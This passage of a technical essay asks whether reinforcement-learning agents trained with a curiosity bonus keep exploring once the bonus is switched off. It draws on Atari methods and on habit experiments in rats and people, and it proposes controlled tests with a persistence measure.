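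Campos and colleagues considered this forgetting a problem because the agent forgot how to explore before it had finished exploring. They kept a frozen copy of the curious policy and trained a separate network on points. That network has an extra action that lets the frozen policy choose the next move. During training, the frozen policy also takes over at random for stretches of play. *Augmenting Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reference* (2023) addresses the same forgetting by replaying snapshots of old behavior to the agent.

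The task network used its extra action most often early in training, then gradually less. Campos and colleagues suspect that the frozen policy made too many exploratory moves between rewards, and that the task network found quicker routes. The extra action remains available at test time, so the finished agent can still use the frozen exploratory policy. An engineer could remove the action, but the agent would lose any useful moves it still got from that policy.

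The pretrained weights may have had a more lasting effect. In altered versions of *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Hero*, where familiar ways of scoring earned no points or incurred a penalty, agents that started from those weights often learned faster but finished with lower scores. Across the standard games, loading every layer except the value head worked better than loading the whole network. This could be because the value head still reflected the curiosity reward, or because of primacy bias. Pretraining another network for the same length of time on a reward unrelated to novelty would help distinguish these explanations.

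### Curiosity in the shared layers

Curiosity can also shape a second policy's features. In *Deep Learning of Intrinsically Motivated Options in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Bagot, Mets and colleagues (2022) trained an "Exploiter" on points and one or more "Explorers" on intrinsic rewards, all from the same stored games. The policies share their early layers, and the Exploiter can call an Explorer to act for a fixed number of steps.

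In a small grid world, Bagot and colleagues gave the agent a map of the cells it had already visited as part of its input. They held the agent's position fixed, changed only this map and observed the network's internal features. When an Exploiter was trained alone, its features barely responded to the map. When it shared layers with an Explorer, its features did respond, and it also learned the task better. So a policy trained only on the task reward can still encode information about what is new, but the experiment did not test whether the Exploiter's actions depended on the map.

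On Atari, the Exploiter was regularly tested with the Explorers switched off. In *Pitfall!*, both Explorers were drawn to objects that reduced their score, while the Exploiter learned to do nothing and scored about zero. It had learned from the Explorers' games without adopting their habits, at least those that lost points. But it also learned no useful skill from them, unlike Never Give Up's zero-weight policy in the same game.

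### Work from 2026

Some recent methods do not fully separate the curious policy from the task policy. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* trains a base policy using only extrinsic returns, but it collects those returns from copies of the base policy that have been updated several times on intrinsic reward. The base policy therefore moves to a point from which the intrinsic updates lead to a good score. In the paper's two-dimensional illustration, it settles a short distance from the task's optimum, where a few updates toward novelty bring it to the optimum. The method's final output is one of the updated copies, so removing its last intrinsic updates would make it worse at the task.

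*Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) compares several exploration objectives, including random network distillation, and points out that an agent can collect varied data during training yet end up with a policy that explores little. The exploration is then in the stored data, which a designer can relabel with the task's reward and reuse. If the finished agent explores very little at zero curiosity weight, it might have explored very little at its training weight too.

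*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) replaces the curious policy with a search that runs many copies of a game, each acting at random for a few steps. The search then picks the surviving copy with the most points, using the prediction error from random network distillation to break ties, and moves the failed copies to that position. It found high-scoring routes with about a tenth of the play that standard curiosity methods need.

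Go-Explore keeps the states along a successful route and discards the actions. It then trains a separate policy to play from near the end of the route, moving the starting point back toward the beginning as the policy improves. The resulting policies set records by a wide margin in *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pitfall!* and *Venture* among methods that use no game-specific knowledge. The finished policy does not need the resets to saved states that the search requires.

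This policy has no curious actions to imitate, so it can't copy a detour as IQL might. Novelty still affects where its training games start, because the search used novelty to choose among routes with equal scores. If a route passes through a pointless side room, some of the games will start there, but the policy will have to learn its own way out.

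## The habit test used on animals and the controls an agent test needs

Psychologists use a standard test called outcome devaluation to detect behavior that outlasts its reward. They train a rat to press a lever for food, make the food unattractive, then return the rat to the lever, which no longer delivers food. The rat should press less if it was pressing to get the food, but carry on as before if pressing has become a habit. Setting the curiosity weight to zero in a trained agent is a similar manipulation, and the animal work is a good guide to what can go wrong.

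### Rats that keep pressing

Adams published the classic experiment on heavy training in 1982, and Nelson (2006) describes it in detail in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*. Rats earned a sugar pellet for every lever press. Some stopped training after 100 pellets and others after 500. Adams then gave half the rats in each group free pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. The other half got a harmless injection and no pellets. He then returned the lever, but pressing it produced nothing. Among the rats that had earned 100 pellets, those given pellets and lithium chloride pressed significantly less than their controls, while the two halves of the 500-pellet group pressed at comparable rates.

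Adams withheld food so that the rats couldn't learn anything new about it during the test. If pellets had come out, even a rat pressing from habit would have met a nauseating pellet after each press and slowed down. In a later session Adams delivered pellets, and all the rats with the aversion pressed less than their controls, including the heavily trained ones. So the heavily trained rats had acquired the aversion too, and had kept pressing during the test despite it.

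Practice alone doesn't explain the result. In another of Adams's experiments, two groups earned the same number of pellets by pressing, but one also received hundreds of free pellets while the lever was out of reach. The group that got free pellets kept pressing after devaluation, while the other pressed less.

Later animal results are mixed. In mice, *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training* reports the same pattern as Adams. But Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained 11 rats for 2 days, 11 for 8 days and 10 for 16 days, and only the 8-day group responded to devaluation. Nelson describes experiments by Colwill and Rescorla in which rats learned several actions for several rewards and stayed sensitive to devaluation however long they trained.

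Habits have been even harder to produce in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts. In one, 74 students learned to avoid electric shocks to their wrists by pressing foot pedals. Thirty-six of them had 6 training trials and 38 had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist, told the student, and counted how often the student still pressed the pedal for that side. Longer training did not produce more of these presses. Two of the other failed attempts were replications of the one published success in people.

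de Wit and colleagues suggest that these tests may be insensitive to the length of training in people. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* later reported success with a mobile game, although its more engaged players, who trained more, were more likely to stay sensitive to devaluation. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, had no luck with the other standard test, in which responding starts to prevent the reward. Anyone who sets an agent's curiosity weight to zero and sees no leftover exploration will face the same doubt about whether the test could have detected it.

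### Why a stored value misses the change

In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan explained these results using reinforcement learning. They proposed that the brain has two ways of valuing an action. One is tree search, which looks ahead through the action's likely consequences. For example, pressing the lever produces a pellet, going to the food tray lets the animal eat it, and eating it is now worth nothing. The other is a cache, a single stored number for how much reward the action has led to in the past. The number for pressing doesn't record that the reward was a sugar pellet, so an aversion to sugar pellets doesn't change it.

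A cached value changes only with new experience of the action, and it changes slowly when the reward is several steps away. Suppose that pressing the lever and going to the tray both have a stored value of 1, that pellets are now worth 0, and that each experience moves a stored value 10% of the way toward the value of what comes next. After ten rounds of pressing and eating, the value of going to the tray has fallen to 0.35, but the value of pressing has fallen only to 0.74 because it can't start to fall until the tray's value has.

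In this theory, the brain relies on whichever estimate is more certain. Tree search makes better use of limited experience, but each step it looks ahead adds some error. With enough training, the cache becomes more reliable for pressing the lever, which is two steps from the food, while tree search keeps control of going to the tray, which is one step away. Tree search also keeps control when a rat must learn about two actions and two rewards, because the rat has less experience with each. Daw and colleagues reproduced all of these patterns in simulations.

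### A critic that is only partly a cache

The Atari agents choose actions from stored values or a stored policy, without tree search. An agent that learns a single value for points and novelty combined is like the overtrained rat, because changing $\beta$ after training can't separate the two rewards.

A critic split by reward source keeps two numbers, so a change in the weight takes effect on the next action. But each number is still a cache, and the task value still assumes that the agent will go on behaving curiously. In the two-cell corridor, each kind of agent would use these values at $\beta = 0$ after training at $\beta = 0.3$:

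| What the agent uses | Next to the coin: take it or turn back | One cell away: toward it or away |
|---|---|---|
| One combined stored value | 1 or 3 | 3 or 3 |
| Separate stored values | 1 or 0 | 0 or 0 |
| Tree search | 1 or 0.81 | 0.9 or 0.81 |

The split critic gets the last step right but has no preference at earlier steps. This looks a little like the overtrained rats, which still respond to devaluation when going to the tray but not when pressing the lever. I wouldn't make much of the resemblance, because Daw and colleagues call the evidence on the tray less persuasive and explain it by errors in looking ahead, and these agents don't look ahead.

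### Where the analogy fails

Devaluation tests whether a rat uses what it knows about the food. Changing $\beta$ doesn't give the agent any knowledge to use. Whether the change can affect behavior depends on the agent's design, and sometimes the design is enough to predict the result without an experiment. A random network distillation agent, whose policy doesn't depend on $\beta$, will fail a devaluation test however long it has trained. The amount of training, which is central to the animal work, matters here only in designs where $\beta$ can influence the agent's actions.

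Selecting the zero-weight policy has no close counterpart in Adams's experiment, because it switches the agent to a different controller without changing the old one. The closest case may be an experiment Nelson describes, in which Coutureau and Killcross temporarily inactivated part of the prefrontal cortex in overtrained rats. The rats became sensitive to the food's value again, which suggests that the goal-directed controller was still present after overtraining.

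Once a food makes a rat sick, the rat no longer has a reason to press a lever for it. An agent may still have good reason to look for points in unfamiliar rooms after the curiosity bonus is removed, so its continued exploration is weaker evidence of habit than the rat's continued pressing.

Agents are easier to test than animals in other respects. A network with frozen weights doesn't learn during the test, so experimenters don't need to withhold rewards to prevent learning. They can also copy a trained agent and run the copies at different curiosity weights from the same starting point, which is impossible with a rat.

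### A test for an agent

No one appears to have published a count of the states an agent visits with its curiosity weight set to zero after training. Recent papers have compared different weights during training. *What You Think is What You See* (2026), which trains vision-language agents with a curiosity bonus, found that weights of 0.1 to 0.3 worked best, while 0.5 distracted the agent from the task. Each weight was used in a separate training run, so the comparison doesn't show how changing the weight would affect a trained agent.

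A proper test could start with a small version of Agent57 in a grid world. It would keep the separate networks and losses but give every policy the same discount factor, say 0.997, and an equal share of the training games. Otherwise, a difference between the curious and zero-weight policies might come from different horizons or amounts of practice.

The simplest never-curious baseline is the same program trained with every curiosity weight set to zero from the start. It has the same architecture, discount factor and number of games, but its games will cover different parts of the map. A second baseline should therefore train from scratch on the curious agent's recorded games, using only the extrinsic reward. If this baseline also makes detours, they probably come from the recorded games, since its weights never trained on the bonus. The tasks need to be easy enough for both baselines to master,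 or the comparison will confuse differences in skill with differences in drive.

In some levels, exploring should be useless because the coin is always in view and the side rooms are always empty, as they were throughout training. Longer detours lower the coin's value more. At a discount factor of 0.997, a 2-step detour lowers it by 0.6%, a 20-step detour by 6% and a 100-step detour by 26%. An agent that makes only the shortest detours has a much weaker leftover drive to explore than one that makes them all. Some episodes should also continue after the agent takes the coin, when it can explore without losing points.

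In other levels, exploring should lead to more reward. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) has a suitable task, Empty Rooms, in which an invisible goal stays in one place for 200 episodes and then moves. An intrinsic reward learned for this task encouraged agents to visit new places until they found the goal, and then to return to it without exploring further. A zero-weight policy should show the same change. Agent57 clears its memory between games, so the test would have to put all the trips to one goal inside a single long episode, and the agent would need to train that way too.

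**Measurements.** The test should record the distinct cells an agent visits and the detours it makes, not its score. Let $D$ be the number of detours per 100 opportunities. Then

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{D_{\beta=0} - D_{\text{baseline}}}{D_{\beta=0.3} - D_{\text{baseline}}}$$

is 0 if the agent at zero weight behaves like the baseline and 1 if switching off curiosity makes no difference. With 80 detours at $\beta = 0.3$, 4 for the baseline and 23 at $\beta = 0$, it comes to 0.25. If the curious agent and the baseline hardly differ, the measure is useless and the experimenter needs another task.

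An agent that moves aimlessly will also visit many cells. To check for a real preference for novelty, the experimenter can offer two equally long routes to the coin, one of which the agent has already used in that episode. An agent with no preference should take the new route about half the time, provided that route is on the left as often as on the right. The program should also log the bonus the agent would have earned, because an agent can keep seeking novelty without visiting new places, for example by moving around near dangerous skulls.

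The failures with human subjects suggest also checking whether the test detects a known amount of persistence. For this check, the curious policy takes over from the baseline at 10% of side-room doors and stays in control until the agent is back on the main route. The formula should then give about 0.1. If the test can't distinguish this agent from an ordinary baseline, failing to find persistence in the real agent is very weak evidence that there is none.

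The number of separately trained agents matters more than the number of test games, because a thousand games from one trained network are like a thousand tests of the same rat. de Wit and colleagues calculated from the earlier success that 16 people in total would be enough, but they used at least 24 per group because small studies tend to exaggerate effects. The Atari papers usually use three training runs, which would be a very small sample.

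At test time, the experimenter should hold the novelty input at zero in some games and leave it running in others. Setting the input to zero in a random half of the training games would ensure that the network has already been trained with a zero input.

The test should also compare dropping the curiosity term with selecting the zero-weight policy. Runs under both conditions should start from the same cells, at several distances from the coin.

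Finally, the experimenter can freeze the agent's lower layers, reset the extrinsic head and retrain only that head on points, with its own greedy policy as the target. This updates the task values without changing the features they depend on. It is most informative in agents whose value heads share their lower layers, like the agent that switches modes. Doing the same to the baseline would show how much harm freezing layers does in general. Retraining another copy with the bonus still in its reward, as in the frozen-bonus control, would show whether the extra training alone was enough to change the behavior.

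### Which result points to which cause

The table includes the three causes of persistence from the corridor example and some other explanations that the controls could reveal.

| Result with curiosity switched off | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The agent searches for a hidden coin, returns directly once it has found it, and makes no extra detours when the coin is in view | Exploring pays |
| The agent with the dropped term wanders when far from the coin, but the zero-weight policy goes straight there, and retraining the head cures the wandering | Task values that still assume curious behavior |
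| The zero-weight policy prefers new routes, and more strongly when the other policies trained with larger curiosity weights | Interference in shared weights |
| That preference remains after retraining the head, but the baseline shows none after the same treatment | Features shaped by curiosity in the frozen layers |
| The preference disappears when the novelty input is zero | A learned response to the novelty signal |
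| The zero-weight policy and the baseline trained on its recorded games make the same detours, but the other baseline doesn't | The recorded games |
| The zero-weight policy makes many detours but takes new and familiar routes equally often | Poor learning, with no sign of curiosity |

Several of these could be true of the same agent. It might follow the novelty signal because doing so helps it find hidden coins, then keep following it when the coin is in plain view. Holding the input at zero would stop the detours in both kinds of level, which would remove the habit but might also make the agent worse at finding hidden coins.

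The easiest first experiment is probably to run the single network's zero-weight policy in the random coin room from the Agent57 paper and record which squares it visits.
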